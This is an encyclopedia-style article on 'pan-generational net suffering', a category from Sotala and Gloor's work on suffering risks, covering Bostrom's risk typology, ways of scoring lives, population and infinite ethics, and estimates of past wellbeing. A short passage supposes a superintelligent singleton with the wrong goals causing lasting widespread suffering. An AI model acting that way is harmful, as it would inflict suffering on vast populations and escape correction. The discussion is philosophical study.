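# Pan-generational net suffering: futures locked into more suffering than happiness across all of history

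## The idea and where it comes from

A pan-generational net suffering outcome is a possible history of the world in which bad lives outnumber good ones, counting everyone who ever lives. A life is bad in this sense if suffering takes up most of it, and good if happiness does. One terrible century is not enough to produce such an outcome, because later generations might be happy enough and numerous enough to outweigh it.

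Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor coined the term "pan-generational net suffering" in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017), a paper in the journal *Informatica*. Both were at the Foundational Research Institute in Berlin, which studied how humanity can best reduce suffering. Earlier writers on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, had worried mostly that it might kill everyone. Sotala and Gloor argued that some futures would be worse than that. They called this danger a suffering risk, or s-risk, which they defined as a risk of severe suffering on a scale vastly exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far.

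That scale seems less extravagant given estimates of how many minds the future could hold. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) estimates that the reachable universe could support at least 10^34 years of biological human life. The estimate is at least 10^54 years of experience if most future minds are digital, meaning that they run on computer hardware, such as conscious AI systems or emulations of human brains. Sotala and Gloor reasoned that with populations of that order, even a small fraction of people in hellish conditions would suffer more than all victims of atrocities, abuse and natural disasters in Earth's history.

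### Bostrom's grid and its empty column

Sotala and Gloor built their categories on a diagram by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The first version, in *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), sorts risks by scope (how many people they threaten) and intensity (how badly they would affect each person). Scope can be personal, local or global, and intensity can be endurable or terminal, which makes six cells. A stolen car is personal and endurable, while a fatal car crash is personal and terminal. A recession in one country is local and endurable, and genocide is local and terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Bostrom called the risks in the sixth cell, global and terminal, existential risks, which would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

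In 2002, Bostrom already used "terminal" to cover lifelong imprisonment and permanent enslavement as well as death, but he did not ask whether either might be worse than dying.

Bostrom's 2013 version of the diagram has more rows and columns. Scope now extends to trans-generational risks, which affect numerous generations, and pan-generational risks, which affect all or almost all future generations. Sotala and Gloor took the term "pan-generational" from here. Severity runs from imperceptible through endurable to crushing, which means death or a permanent and drastic loss of quality of life. A risk is existential if it is at least pan-generational in scope and at least crushing in severity. Bostrom put two further labels in brackets past the edge of the diagram, "cosmic" for scope and "hellish" for severity. He explained "hellish" in a note, saying that on some theories of value, certain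 states of being, such as horrible incurable diseases, are much worse than nonexistence. He said he would not explore this possibility in that paper, and he put no example in the hellish column.

Sotala and Gloor filled the hellish column by analogy with individual lives. They wrote that people commonly accept that some fates are worse than death, and gave the example of being held by torturers for a long time, with no chance of rescue, and then killed. They also cited a survey of hospital patients with severe illnesses, most of whom rated incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube or confinement to bed as worse than death. Sotala and Gloor conceded that such patients are partly guessing about conditions they have not lived through, so they added evidence from countries that allow voluntary euthanasia, where some people in bad conditions choose to die. If one person can suffer a fate worse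 than a "terminal" one, they argued, a civilisation may be able to as well, and in the column's global row they entered a "global hellscape".

The analogy is limited because a patient can compare her own life with death and say which is worse, but a civilisation contains many lives, some good and some bad. We need a rule for weighing those lives together before we can judge whether its survival would be worse than its extinction.

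### The scoring and the three outcomes

Sotala and Gloor's rule is deliberately crude. A predominantly happy life scores +1, a predominantly unhappy life scores −1, and never existing scores 0. If most lives are unhappy, the total is negative, and by this rule it would have been better had nobody existed. The rule simplifies in several ways, such as scoring mild and extreme misery the same, but it does show that a future can be worse than extinction even if many of the people in it are happy.

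They then distinguished three kinds of outcome. In an astronomical suffering outcome, some fraction of a huge population at some time suffers so much that the total exceeds all earlier suffering on Earth many times over, however much happiness exists alongside it. In a net suffering outcome, more people at some time have mostly unhappy lives than mostly happy ones. In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, the same is true when counting everyone who will ever live.

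"Net" suggests a balance, which the category does measure, but Sotala and Gloor explained in a footnote that they meant it as an equivalent of Bostrom's "global", a word they avoided because it might suggest a single planet. "Pan-generational net" therefore combines two of Bostrom's steps of scope, one for how many people live under the conditions at a given time and one for how many generations do. *A New Typology of Risks*, an article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), criticizes Bostrom's diagram for putting a generational category on the same axis as personal, local and global, which describe how far a risk reaches in space. Sotala and Gloor's scheme at least separates the two, since a net outcome concerns one time and a pan-generational outcome concerns all of them.

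A toy example makes the differences concrete. Take a world with room for 100 people, whose history so far consists of one miserable life and one happy life. Three more generations follow, and then the world ends. Every miserable life contains the same amount of suffering, and ten miserable lives at once count as astronomical, because together they contain ten times the suffering of the past. (The factor of ten is arbitrary. Sotala and Gloor gave no number.)

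| The three generations | Balance over all lives | Kind of outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 10 miserable and 90 happy people in each | +240 | Astronomical only |
| 3 miserable and 2 happy people in the first, then 100 happy people in each of the others | +199 | Net only |
| 60 miserable and 40 happy people in the first, then 10 miserable and 90 happy in each of the others | +140 | Astronomical and net |
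| 60 miserable and 40 happy people in each | −60 | All three |
| At any moment 3 happy people, who live 80 years, and 2 miserable people, who live 20 years before others take their place (a generation here is 80 years) | −15 | Pan-generational only |

The first row scales down an example from the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala* (2018), in which Sotala imagined one galaxy of people in terrible pain and 500 galaxies of happy people. In the third row, things are bad now but enough happy people come later to make up for it, which is what an optimist about a miserable present has in mind. Sotala and Gloor allowed that many value systems might accept a net suffering outcome if it led to a larger number of happy lives afterwards. The fourth row has no later happy people to make up for the suffering.

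In the last row, miserable lives outnumber happy ones 24 to 9, but they are so short that most people alive at every moment in that world's history are happy. It is debatable whether a short bad life should cancel a long good one, but the outcome meets Sotala and Gloor's definition as written.

The definition of pan-generational net suffering concerns only the total across all lives, although Sotala and Gloor described the case as a world where "things would never get better". If the third generation of the fourth world had 55 happy people and 45 miserable ones, things would have got better, but the balance over all lives would still be −30. A long bad period followed by a modest recovery can therefore produce the outcome, just as permanently bad conditions can. If happiness and suffering were otherwise finely balanced across history, a few thousand miserable survivors of a disaster and their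 miserable descendants could also push the total below zero. They might suffer far less than all earlier life on Earth, in which case the outcome would not strictly meet the definition of an s-risk. In practice the literature is about enormous populations, where pan-generational net suffering and s-risks usually go together.

### Extinction, worthless futures and existential catastrophe

In the scoring, everyone who might have lived after an extinction gets a 0, so the future doesn't change the total. If humanity and everything else that can feel died out tomorrow, the balance over all of history would stay where the lives already lived had left it, whether above or below zero.

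A future can also score zero even if a civilisation survives in it. Sotala and Gloor took the idea of value extinction from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In value extinction, some form of humanity may live on, but an AI runs the future by values that everyone alive today would consider worthless. Bostrom described a related case in which intelligent machines replace biological life and build a rich and capable economy, but none of them is conscious, so nobody enjoys the wealth or suffers. Such a future loses the good that could have existed. A net suffering future has conscious inhabitants, and most of their lives score below zero.

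All of these can be existential catastrophes, the events that existential risks threaten to bring about. In 2013 Bostrom restated the definition: a risk is existential if it threatens to drive Earth-originating intelligent life extinct prematurely, or to permanently and drastically destroy its potential for "desirable future development". A risk can therefore be existential without threatening extinction. Bostrom then divided such risks into human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. A pan-generational net suffering outcome would most often be a flawed realisation, in which humanity reaches technological maturity (something close to the greatest feasible control over nature) in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". "Dismally" means that the civilisation achieves only a small part of the value it could have had, and by the simple scoring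 a civilisation with more bad lives than good has negative value. "Irremediably" means that nobody can feasibly put things right. The outcome would be permanent stagnation if humanity never reached maturity and lived badly until the end, and subsequent ruination if a good start went permanently wrong.

One of Bostrom's illustrations comes close to the idea. He imagined a small human population living miserably in a wrecked ecosystem, with great technological powers lying unused, and said that people would generally agree to call this an existential catastrophe if nobody reversed it. That condition separates pan-generational net suffering from net suffering during one period. If later generations more than make up for a miserable age, that age has not permanently destroyed humanity's potential.

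Writers disagree about whether all s-risks are existential risks. Max Daniel, in his 2017 talk *Why S-risks are the worst existential risks, and how to prevent them*, put s-risks in the top right corner of Bostrom's diagram and treated all of them as a subclass of existential risk. Sotala took a more cautious view in the Future of Life Institute interview. He thought that the answer depends on how one reads "potential", that the case is clearest where most people suffer, and that an astronomical outcome affecting a small fraction of the population might not qualify. His reading fits Bostrom's wording better, since a civilisation with 500 happy galaxies and one miserable one has realised most of its potential. Pan-generational net suffering counts as an existential risk under either reading.

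Some existential catastrophes are worse than others. Bostrom noted that one could even be beneficial if it prevented a worse one that would otherwise certainly have happened. In 2002, he had already written that his treatment of extinction as a disaster assumes that being alive is not worse than not existing. Sotala and Gloor complained that in much of the later discussion, people used "existential risk" to mean only extinction and overlooked futures of negative value.

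### Permanence, and a phrase that few took up

Sotala and Gloor wrote of a world locked into bad conditions, and other researchers have since studied lock-in as a subject of its own. Lock-in is an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes are likely for some important feature of the world. A singleton, Bostrom's word for a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, might cause lock-in. Sotala and Gloor thought a superintelligence was the most likely way for a singleton to arise soon, and they expected that it could then prevent almost any outcome, including widespread suffering. With the wrong goals, it could also cause that suffering. Sotala and Gloor said little about what would keep suffering greater than happiness for the rest of history, and mostly noted that the particular dangers they discussed could lead to any of the three outcomes.

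The phrase "pan-generational net suffering" has rarely been used outside the 2017 paper and the interview a year later in which Sotala explained it. Later writers have tended to sort s-risks by cause. *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, by DiGiovanni, for instance, separates incidental s-risks, which are side effects of large projects with other aims, from agential ones, where someone powerful intends the harm, and natural ones, which arise without anyone's involvement. That classification is more useful for finding ways to intervene, but it doesn't address whether the suffering outweighs the happiness in the same history. Most of the work that bears on that question comes from people studying lock-in, animal welfare and population ethics, who rarely use Sotala and Gloor's term.

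## Counting lives and adding them up across history

Before anyone can count good and bad lives, they have to decide which are which. Sotala and Gloor used the test of whether suffering or happiness takes up most of a life. This test is based on hedonism, the theory that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make a life go well or badly for the person living it.

### What makes a life bad

Other theories of wellbeing classify some lives differently than hedonism does. Take the case of a historian with a painful illness who feels more pain than pleasure over her lifetime. A hedonist scores her life −1. Life-satisfaction theories, on which wellbeing consists in a person's own overall judgement of her life, score it +1 if she looks back on it with approval. Preference theories, on which wellbeing consists in getting what one wants, may also score it +1 if she wanted above all to finish her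 books and did so. So may objective-list theories, which treat things like knowledge and friendship as good for people whether or not they enjoy them. Conversely, a man who spends fifty pleasant years under sedation, without friends and without doing anything he had hoped to do, has a good life according to hedonism and a bad one according to most of the other theories.

Sotala and Gloor pointed out that people in enormous suffering probably also have unsatisfied preferences and lack most of the things on the objective lists. The choice of theory therefore makes little difference to whether an outcome is astronomical, since the lives involved are hellish. It matters more for a net or pan-generational outcome, where middling lives can determine which side has the majority.

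Within any of these theories, it is also hard to say where the zero point between good and bad lives is. In *Better than nothing*, Brown (2023) examined several common definitions of a good or bad life and found a weakness in each. One definition is that a life is bad if never existing would have been better for the person. Brown objects that to say one world is better for someone than another is to compare her lives in the two worlds, and a person who never exists has no life to compare. He adds that we can call a woman's life wretched and still doubt that her parents harmed her by having her, because never being born would not have given her a better life.

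Sotala and Gloor's wording is closer to a second definition, on which a life is bad if it contains more bad than good. For a hedonist that means more pain than pleasure, but this test can misrank lives if pain counts for more than pleasure. If pain counts double, a life with *x* units of pleasure and *y* units of pain has the value *x* − 2*y*. A life with 12 units of pleasure and 8 of pain is then worth −4, and a life with 1 of pleasure and 2 of pain is worth −3. Judged by the raw amounts, the first life is good and the second bad, even though the first is worse. We could compare the weighted amounts instead, but then we need to know how much pleasure makes up for a given pain, and the obvious answer, "enough to make the life good overall", is circular.

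A third definition compares each life with an empty one, such as one spent entirely in a coma, without pleasure or pain. This gives sensible verdicts on both lives in the example, since each is worse than 0. But some people think a life in a coma is itself bad, and a preference theory that only ranks whole lives may have no separate goods and bads to take away. Brown also considers whether a life would be better if it were longer or shorter. A life seems good if every extra stretch makes it better, and bad if every extra stretch makes it worse. He shows that no definition based on how a life's value changes over time works for every theory of wellbeing, so any such definition has to exclude some theories from the start.

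For a hedonist, the empty life is probably the best zero point, but the philosopher Thomas Nagel would have put zero lower. He held that experience itself has positive value, apart from the good and bad things we experience. If he was right, a life with somewhat more suffering than happiness can still be worth living, and Sotala and Gloor's test would give −1 to some lives that are good for the people living them.

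Lee, in *The Neutrality of Life*, argues against Nagel by asking how the extra value depends on a life's length. If it grows in proportion to length, a long enough life of neutral experience is better than an excellent life of normal length. If every life gets the same fixed bonus *b*, a one-minute life whose agony amounts to just less than *b* is worth living. That agony could be extreme, because Nagel's followers need the bonus to be large enough to make up for 73 years of a mildly bad life. Lee finds both results unacceptable, and argues that every other way of relating the bonus to length leads to a version of one or the other. The fixed bonus would be a particular problem when adding up lives across history, because a history full of very short, agonising lives could count as a history of good ones.

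Researchers have also used surveys to estimate the point on a scale from 0 to 10 at which wellbeing turns from negative to positive. Dupret and Plant (2026), in *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes*, collected eight such estimates, which range from 0.56 to 6.05 and average 2.82. Several come from samples of about 100 people or fewer, and the answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a British pilot survey, one group put the point where life is no longer worth living at 1.26, while another put the balance between being satisfied and dissatisfied at 5.30. A life rated 4 out of 10 would therefore count as good if the neutral point is the first figure, but bad if it is the second.

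Dupret and Plant see problems with putting the line at either 5 or 0. If it is at 5, prolonging the lives of the many people who rate their lives below 5 harms them. If it is at 0, no life can be bad, even one of constant agony, because nobody can report a score below 0. A number in between avoids both results, but no theory supports it. They suggest that the line may differ from one measure to another. A hedonist could put it at 5 on a scale of happiness, where people are neither happy nor unhappy, while someone who thinks that wellbeing is life satisfaction might let each person decide where it lies.

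### Majorities and sums

To count good and bad lives, we only need to know whether each one has positive or negative welfare, but to sum welfare we also need to know how good or bad each life is. In *Better than nothing*, Brown compares this problem to measuring temperature. Celsius puts zero at the freezing point of water by convention, and Fahrenheit puts it elsewhere. If the zero of a welfare scale is also conventional, we can still say that one person's life is better than another's, but we can't use the scale to work out whether a large population has more total welfare than a small one. Lowering every score by some amount lowers the total by that amount times the number of lives. In a history of a trillion lives, lowering each score by a tenth of a point takes 100 billion off the total.

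Even if everyone agrees on the scores, counting and summing can give opposite answers. Suppose 60 people have lives worth −1 and 40 have lives worth +10. Most lives are bad, so the history meets Sotala and Gloor's definition of pan-generational net suffering, but the sum is −60 + 400 = +340. If the signs are reversed, most lives are good but the sum is −340.

The share of bad lives needed to make the sum negative depends on how bad they are compared with how good the good ones are. If good lives are worth *g* on average and bad lives −*b*, the sum is negative when the share of bad lives is greater than *g*/(*g* + *b*). This threshold is one half if *g* and *b* are equal, 10/11 (about 91%) in the first example, and 1/11 (about 9%) in the second.

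Sotala and Gloor's definition includes the phrase "summed over all the people that will ever live", but it compares numbers of people. If each good life scores +1 and each bad life −1, counting people and summing scores give the same result, because the sum is the number of good lives minus the number of bad ones. The difference does matter for judging how bad such a history would be. A count ignores how long people live, for instance. In the earlier example, the 24 short, miserable lives total 480 years, while the 9 long, happy ones total 720.

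The simplest theory in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people exist, is the Total View. As Thornley describes it, good lives get positive numbers, bad lives negative numbers and neutral lives zero, and the numbers are then added up. This implies that adding lives barely worth living makes a population better, which some people dislike. A theory can avoid that implication by subtracting a fixed amount from each life's number before summing. In the example with 60 lives at −1 and 40 at +10, subtracting more than 3.4 from each makes the total negative. That would be a reason to think the history bad, but it wouldn't show that suffering outweighs happiness in it, since someone whose life is worth +2 is happy on balance whatever a theory subtracts.

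### Trend and total

The remaining examples give each life +1 or −1, so counting lives and summing their welfare give the same answer. We can still misjudge a history if we confuse its total with its trend, and Sotala and Gloor's phrase "things would never get better" makes that mistake easy. The table shows two histories of five generations. Each "balance" entry is the number of happy lives minus the number of miserable ones.

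| | Generation 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improves too late: balance | −50 | −30 | −10 | +10 | +20 |
| Improves too late: running total | −50 | −80 | −90 | −80 | −60 |
| Stays bad after a happy start: balance | +100 | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Stays bad after a happy start: running total | +100 | +90 | +80 | +70 | +60 |

In the first history, each generation does better than the one before, and the last two are mostly happy. People alive at the end might reasonably say that things have got much better, but the total over all lives is −60, so this history meets the formal definition of pan-generational net suffering. In the second, life turns bad after the first generation and never recovers. That fits the phrase "things would never get better", but the total is +60, and it would take many more bad generations to bring it below zero.

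"Getting better" is ambiguous, as Brown shows with a race between a hare and a tortoise. The hare starts fast and tires, while the tortoise keeps a steady pace and catches up at the finish. In the second half, the hare is ahead but the tortoise is running faster, so either could be said to be doing better. Similarly, the third generation of the first history is better off than the second but still lowers the running total, because its balance is negative. The total starts to rise only when happy people are in the majority. The most charitable reading of Sotala and Gloor's phrase is that things never get good enough, for enough people, to make up for the bad lives.

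Some people think the order of good and bad times also matters. Masny, in *The Shape of History*, compares a history that moves from hardship to flourishing with one that moves from flourishing to hardship. The same people could exist in both, and each person's life could be just as good in either, only at a different time. Many people feel the improving history is better, but Masny thinks this is true only in some cases. He borrows a thought experiment in which each generation, like mayflies, dies before the next one hatches and leaves nothing behind. If lives in that world improve only because storms and earthquakes become rarer, he thinks the improving history is no better than its reverse. In his view, the shape of history matters when it involves passing on and sustaining valuable parts of culture, such as traditions, works of art or relations of equality.

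If Masny is right, two histories with the same negative total can differ in value. The first history in the table, run backwards, would go from +20 to −50 and still add up to −60. Sotala and Gloor's definition puts both versions in the same category.

### Past and future

Whether a future meets the definition also depends on whether we start the count at the beginning of history or today. Suppose all lives so far sum to −100 and all future lives will sum to +60. The whole-history total is −40, so this is a pan-generational net suffering outcome even though most people from now on will be happy. If the past was +100 and the future will be −60, the total is +40, and the definition doesn't apply despite most people from now on being miserable.

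Sotala and Gloor's phrase "all the people that will ever live" most naturally includes people who have already died. But Bostrom's original term "pan-generational" covered only future generations, which is some reason to read the phrase as meaning only future people.

A negative total for all of history means, on Sotala and Gloor's scoring, that it would have been better if nobody had ever existed, while a negative total for the future means that it would be better if nobody existed from now on. In *On what matters*, the moral philosopher Parfit (2011) considered both. He was inclined to believe that happiness had outweighed suffering in the parts of the past he knew about. His discussion of the future was brief and inconclusive, as Mogensen notes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, but he leaned towards thinking that the good would outweigh the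 bad there too. Someone could agree with him about the future and still think he was wrong about the past.

If he was wrong about the past, extinction could itself lock in pan-generational net suffering. With a past of −100, the end of all life tomorrow would fix the total at −100 without any further suffering, even though Sotala and Gloor introduced the category to describe futures worse than extinction. A future of +60 would be better than extinction, but the total would be −40, so history would still be in the category. With a past of +100 and a future of −60, the total would be +40, which is outside the category, although extinction would have been better than that future.

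We therefore need only the future total to find out whether a future is worse than extinction. Moral theories differ on whether past lives should affect our choices in some other way.

When populations grow, the most recent generations can outweigh all earlier ones in the whole-history total. Suppose the first generation is one person and each generation is twice as large as the one before. The first nine generations are all happy, which makes 511 happy lives. The tenth has 512 people, all of them miserable, and then the world ends. If each happy life counts as +1 and each miserable life as −1, the running total rises to +511 over the first nine generations and then drops to −1. The history as a whole contains more bad lives than good, even though nine of its ten generations were happy.

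Doubling always has this effect, because each generation has one more member than all earlier generations combined. Slower growth weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. If each generation is 1.5 times as large as the one before, then after many generations the last contains about a third of everyone who has ever lived, and the last two together contain more than half.

The doubling case also shows that a single life can move a history in or out of the category. If one of the 512 people in the last generation had been happy, the total would have been +1. It is hard to argue that this one life makes the difference between an acceptable history and a terrible one, so when the total is near zero, its size is more informative than its sign.

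### Histories without an end

The histories in these examples all end. If a history goes on forever or contains infinitely many people, there may be no total. Askell (2018) argues in *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics* that this is more than a theoretical concern, because current cosmology is at least consistent with an infinite universe containing infinitely many people.

If successive generations have balances of +1, −2, +3, −4, and so on, the running total goes 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3, changing sign forever as it grows in size. Standard mathematics leaves such a sum undefined. Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, uses the hyperreal numbers, a richer system that contains infinitely large quantities of different sizes. There, 1 + 1 + 1 + … equals an infinite number ω, and 2 + 2 + 2 + … equals 2ω. But 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … equals either ω/2 + 1/2 or −ω/2, depending on an arbitrary choice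 in constructing the hyperreals. Ord treats its sign as indeterminate, so on this view there is no answer to whether this history is good or bad on balance.

Counting people instead of adding welfare doesn't solve the problem. Ord describes a universe with infinitely many planets, where 99% of the people on each are happy and 1% are miserable, and a second universe with the percentages reversed. In either universe we could pair every happy person with a miserable one, with nobody left over, because there are infinitely many of both. By the usual mathematical test the two groups are equally numerous, so neither is a majority. Most people would still say the first universe is mostly happy. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) calls it plausible, "though far from indisputable", that we can make sense of such proportions in an infinite population.

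One natural way to add up happiness and suffering across history is to look at how many people are happy at each moment. Cain (1995), in *Infinite Utility*, shows that this method can fail badly. He imagines an infinite universe with infinitely many immortal people. They never move, and any finite region contains only finitely many of them. A sphere one foot across appears and grows by a foot in diameter each year. Everyone inside it suffers, and everyone outside it is happy.

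At any moment, finitely many people suffer inside the sphere while infinitely many outside it are happy, so in Sotala and Gloor's terms there is never a net suffering outcome. But the sphere eventually reaches everyone. Each person outside it has a limited number of happy years and then suffers forever, so every life is bad overall, and this is a pan-generational net suffering outcome. If people instead suffer outside the sphere and are happy inside it, those suffering are always in the majority, but every life is good overall. Cain thinks it is clear that we should prefer this second universe, since everyone in it suffers for a limited time and is then happy forever. The blog post *Infinite Spheres of Utility* (2006) gives a simpler version in which one person each day moves permanently from a blissful sphere to one of agony.

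Cain was responding to Peter Vallentyne's proposal for comparing two actions with infinite consequences. Vallentyne proposed that one action produces more good than another if, after some time, its running total stays ahead forever. By this test, the sphere of suffering is better, because at every date the happiness so far is infinite and the suffering finite.

The same problem can arise even if nobody is immortal and the population is always finite. In a case constructed by Cain, a world starts with one person, and its population triples at the end of every month. Everyone lives for 80 years and one month, with no pain in the first month and a headache for the other 80 years. If a month without a headache is worth +1 and a month with one is worth −1, each complete life is worth 1 − 960 = −959. But because the population grows so fast, there are always at least twice as many people in their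 first month as there are older people, so most people feel fine at every moment.

The two ways of adding conflict only because this world never ends. If it ended after four months, it would have had 27 inhabitants, 18 of whom would have died painlessly in their first month. Adding month by month would give 1 + 1 + 3 + 9 = 14, and adding life by life would also give 14. In the endless version, no generation dies young, so everyone has the full 80 years of headache. The monthly sums grow without limit, while each life adds another −959.

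Sotala and Gloor's definition counts lives, so it gives the right answer in both of Cain's cases. It fails in his variant where the sphere grows as before but everyone lives for exactly 80 years. Some people then live and die outside the sphere and others inside it, and history contains infinitely many good lives and infinitely many bad ones. Cain suggests comparing outcomes person by person where that settles the matter, and using Vallentyne's running totals where it doesn't, as in this variant. He warns, however, that the running totals may depend on the observer, because relativity allows observers in relative motion to disagree about which events are simultaneous.

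Expansionism, which Askell discusses and the philosopher Arntzenius has defended, is a repair that treats space and time alike. It starts from a finite region of space and time and lets the region grow at a steady rate until it has taken in everything. One world is better than another if, however we expand the region, its total within the region eventually becomes higher and stays higher. This gives the answer most people want for Ord's planets, because any large enough region of the first universe contains mostly happy people. It gives no answer for Cain's sphere, because a region that spreads quickly through space takes in mostly people the sphere has not yet reached, while one that spreads slowly enough takes in mostly people already inside the sphere.

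Expansionism's failure to give a verdict on a strange case may be tolerable, but its conflict with the Pareto principle is more serious. The principle says that if two worlds contain the same people, and some are better off in the second while nobody is worse off, then the second world is better. Askell's example uses two worlds, each with infinitely many islands and four people on each island. Both worlds contain the same people, who fall into three infinite groups, X, Y and Z. In the first world, Balmy, the people in X are happy and everyone else is miserable. In the second, Blustery, the people in Y are happy too, and only those in Z are miserable. Blustery is better for everyone in Y and worse for nobody, so the Pareto principle ranks it above Balmy.

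But people live on different islands in the two worlds. In Balmy, every island has three people from X and one from Y or Z. In Blustery, every island has three people from Z and one from X or Y. Both arrangements are possible because each group is infinite. As a region expands, three out of four people in it are happy in Balmy and one out of four in Blustery, so Balmy is better according to expansionism. Counted the same way, most lives in Blustery are bad, although everyone there is at least as well off as in Balmy. Askell regards this as a convincing refutation of expansionism, because ethics is concerned with how people fare and not particularly with where they are.

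*Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024) explains why the Pareto principle also conflicts with a strong form of impartiality, on which it makes no difference who has which life. Suppose people stand in a line that is endless in both directions, with everyone to the right of some point happy and everyone to the left miserable. If the miserable person nearest that point becomes happy, one person is better off and nobody is worse off, so the new line is better by the Pareto principle. But the new pattern is the old one shifted by one place, so the two are equally good under strong impartiality. This conflict cannot arise in a finite population, where making one more person happy always changes the number of happy people.

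Askell keeps the Pareto principle and combines it with three other assumptions, among them that "at least as good as" is transitive. She derives from these that most pairs of infinite worlds are incomparable, meaning that neither world is at least as good as the other, and she accepts this conclusion.

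## Whether suffering has outweighed happiness so far

Some philosophers have thought we can tell that suffering has outweighed happiness without surveying actual lives. The German pessimist Arthur Schopenhauer argued in *The World as Will and Representation* that all striving comes from a lack, and that lack is painful. Getting what we want ends the pain until we want something else or become bored. On this view, pleasure is only the end of a pain. If he was right, happiness can at best bring a life back to zero, and the total over all lives has been negative since the first creature suffered.

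Eduard von Hartmann took up this pessimism in *Philosophy of the Unconscious* (1869), but he thought that some pleasures are more than relief, so he had to compare the amounts of pleasure and pain. He went through health, love, friendship, ambition, art and much else, and concluded that together they bring more pain than pleasure. He also denied that progress would change this, because he thought people feel their suffering more keenly as they become more intelligent and sensitive. He considered the belief that humanity will be happy one day the last of three illusions, after the beliefs that we can be happy in this life and in an afterlife.

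Contestabile (2022) contrasts this tradition with modern surveys such as the World Happiness Report, which suggest that happy people outnumber suffering ones. Hartmann would have answered that people deceive themselves about their own lives, but a pessimist then has to explain why his estimate of their happiness is better than their own. Schopenhauer's first step is also doubtful. A hungry woman walking home to a good dinner lacks something, but she may enjoy the walk more because she is hungry.

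Schopenhauer also held that it is pointless to ask whether there is more good or evil in the world, because later good can never make up for an evil, a claim no survey could refute. In a summary of Mogensen's paper *The weight of suffering*, Southan separates the question of how much happiness and suffering there has been from how to weigh one against the other. Evidence about the past bears only on the first question.

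### How many people have lived, and how long

The Population Reference Bureau's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* estimates that about 117 billion people had been born by 2022, about 102 billion of them before 1850. No demographic data exist for more than 99% of the human past, so the Bureau multiplied rough population sizes by assumed birth rates. For the period before 1 CE, it used 80 births a year per 1,000 people because it assumed life expectancy at birth was about 10 years.

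A blog post, Random Lives' *How many people have ever lived?* (2026), disputes that assumption. Its author could find no record of a stable population with such short lives, and assumed a life expectancy of 24 years for farming peoples and 30 for hunter-gatherers. These assumptions give about 66 billion births, with a plausible range of 55 to 82 billion. The post's population figures before 10,000 BC are mostly guesses, but only about 3 billion of the births fall in that period.

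The two estimates use broadly similar population sizes, so most of the 50 billion extra people in the Bureau's figure would have died as babies or small children. Including them greatly increases the number of lives but adds very little to the total years humans have lived.

Early death was common in the past. Our World in Data's *Mortality in the past* (2019) collects evidence from ancient burial sites, parish registers and hunter-gatherer societies, and finds similar rates everywhere. About a quarter of newborns died in their first year, and about half died before they grew up. If half of the people born before 1850 died as children, the Population Reference Bureau's estimate of births implies a little over 50 billion child deaths.

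### What people report about their lives

In chapter 9 of *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill asks how many people have lives with positive wellbeing. The blog Astral Codex Ten summarises the studies he used. One method combines a survey in which people rated their own lives on a numerical scale with another in which different people said where on such a scale a life stops being worth living. Between 5 and 10% of the first group rated their lives below the second group's neutral point, which was 0.6 out of 10 in Ghana and Kenya and between 1 and 2 in Britain. Some of the estimates collected by Dupret and Plant put the neutral point near 5, and by that standard many more lives would count as bad.

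Other researchers asked people whether their lives had contained more happiness or more suffering. Of the Americans who answered, 16% reported more suffering, 40% more happiness, and 44% about equal amounts. Nine percent wished they had never been born. A survey in India gave similar results.

By Sotala and Gloor's definition, the 44% count as neither good nor bad, and good lives outnumber bad ones by 40 to 16. The result reverses if a life must contain more happiness than suffering to be worthwhile. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* cites research by the psychologist Lucius Caviola and colleagues, who found that people require considerably more happiness than suffering before they call a life worthwhile. At least 60% of the Americans in the survey would fall short of that standard.

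Experience sampling, in which researchers contact people at random moments of the day, relies less on memory. In a study that MacAskill describes, researchers asked people whether they would skip the experience of whatever they were doing if the outcome would be the same. They chose to skip 40% of their waking hours. The title of critter.blog's *40% of the average life isn't worth living* (2022) overstates this finding, because people might skip a dull train journey that isn't painful, and the share of time they skip doesn't measure how good the rest is. The researchers also compared the experiences with one another and estimated that about 12% of people would skip life as a whole.

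Astral Codex Ten estimates from these studies that about 10% of people today have bad lives. Its author finds it odd that the figures for the United States and India are so close, given the difference in wealth. He suggests, as one possible explanation, that people judge their lives by comparison with those around them. If so, a medieval peasant might have given much the same answers as a modern American, and we would learn little from their answers about how much either had suffered.

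Surveys of communities that live mostly off the land are the closest we have to a survey of the premodern world. *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* (Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 2,966 people at 19 sites on five continents. Most sites had estimated incomes below $1,000 a year per person, yet average life satisfaction was 6.8 out of 10. Four sites averaged above 8, and the lowest averaged 5.1. In the Gallup World Poll, no country with a GDP per person below $4,500 averaged above 5.5. Part of the gap comes from Gallup's wording, which asks people to place their lives on an imaginary ladder and tends to produce lower scores.

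A smaller study, *Happy just because*, asked open-ended questions of 474 adults among the Tsimane' of Bolivia, the Baka of Cameroon and the Punan of Borneo. Their average satisfaction was only slightly above neutral. They gave reasons mostly when they were dissatisfied, as if being moderately happy needed no explanation.

These results count against the idea that life without modern wealth must be miserable. But the people interviewed live in today's world, and all of them survived long enough to be interviewed, so the results leave out the half of humanity who died in childhood.

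Whether bad lives outnumber good ones could depend on those children. Suppose everyone who died before growing up had a bad life, and so did 10% of the rest. On the Bureau's figures, about 51 billion children died before 1850. Another 6.3 billion people were born between 1850 and 1950, and at least a quarter of them died as children, since the global child mortality rate was still one in four in 1950. That comes to roughly 59 billion bad lives and 58 billion good ones, even without counting child deaths since 1950.

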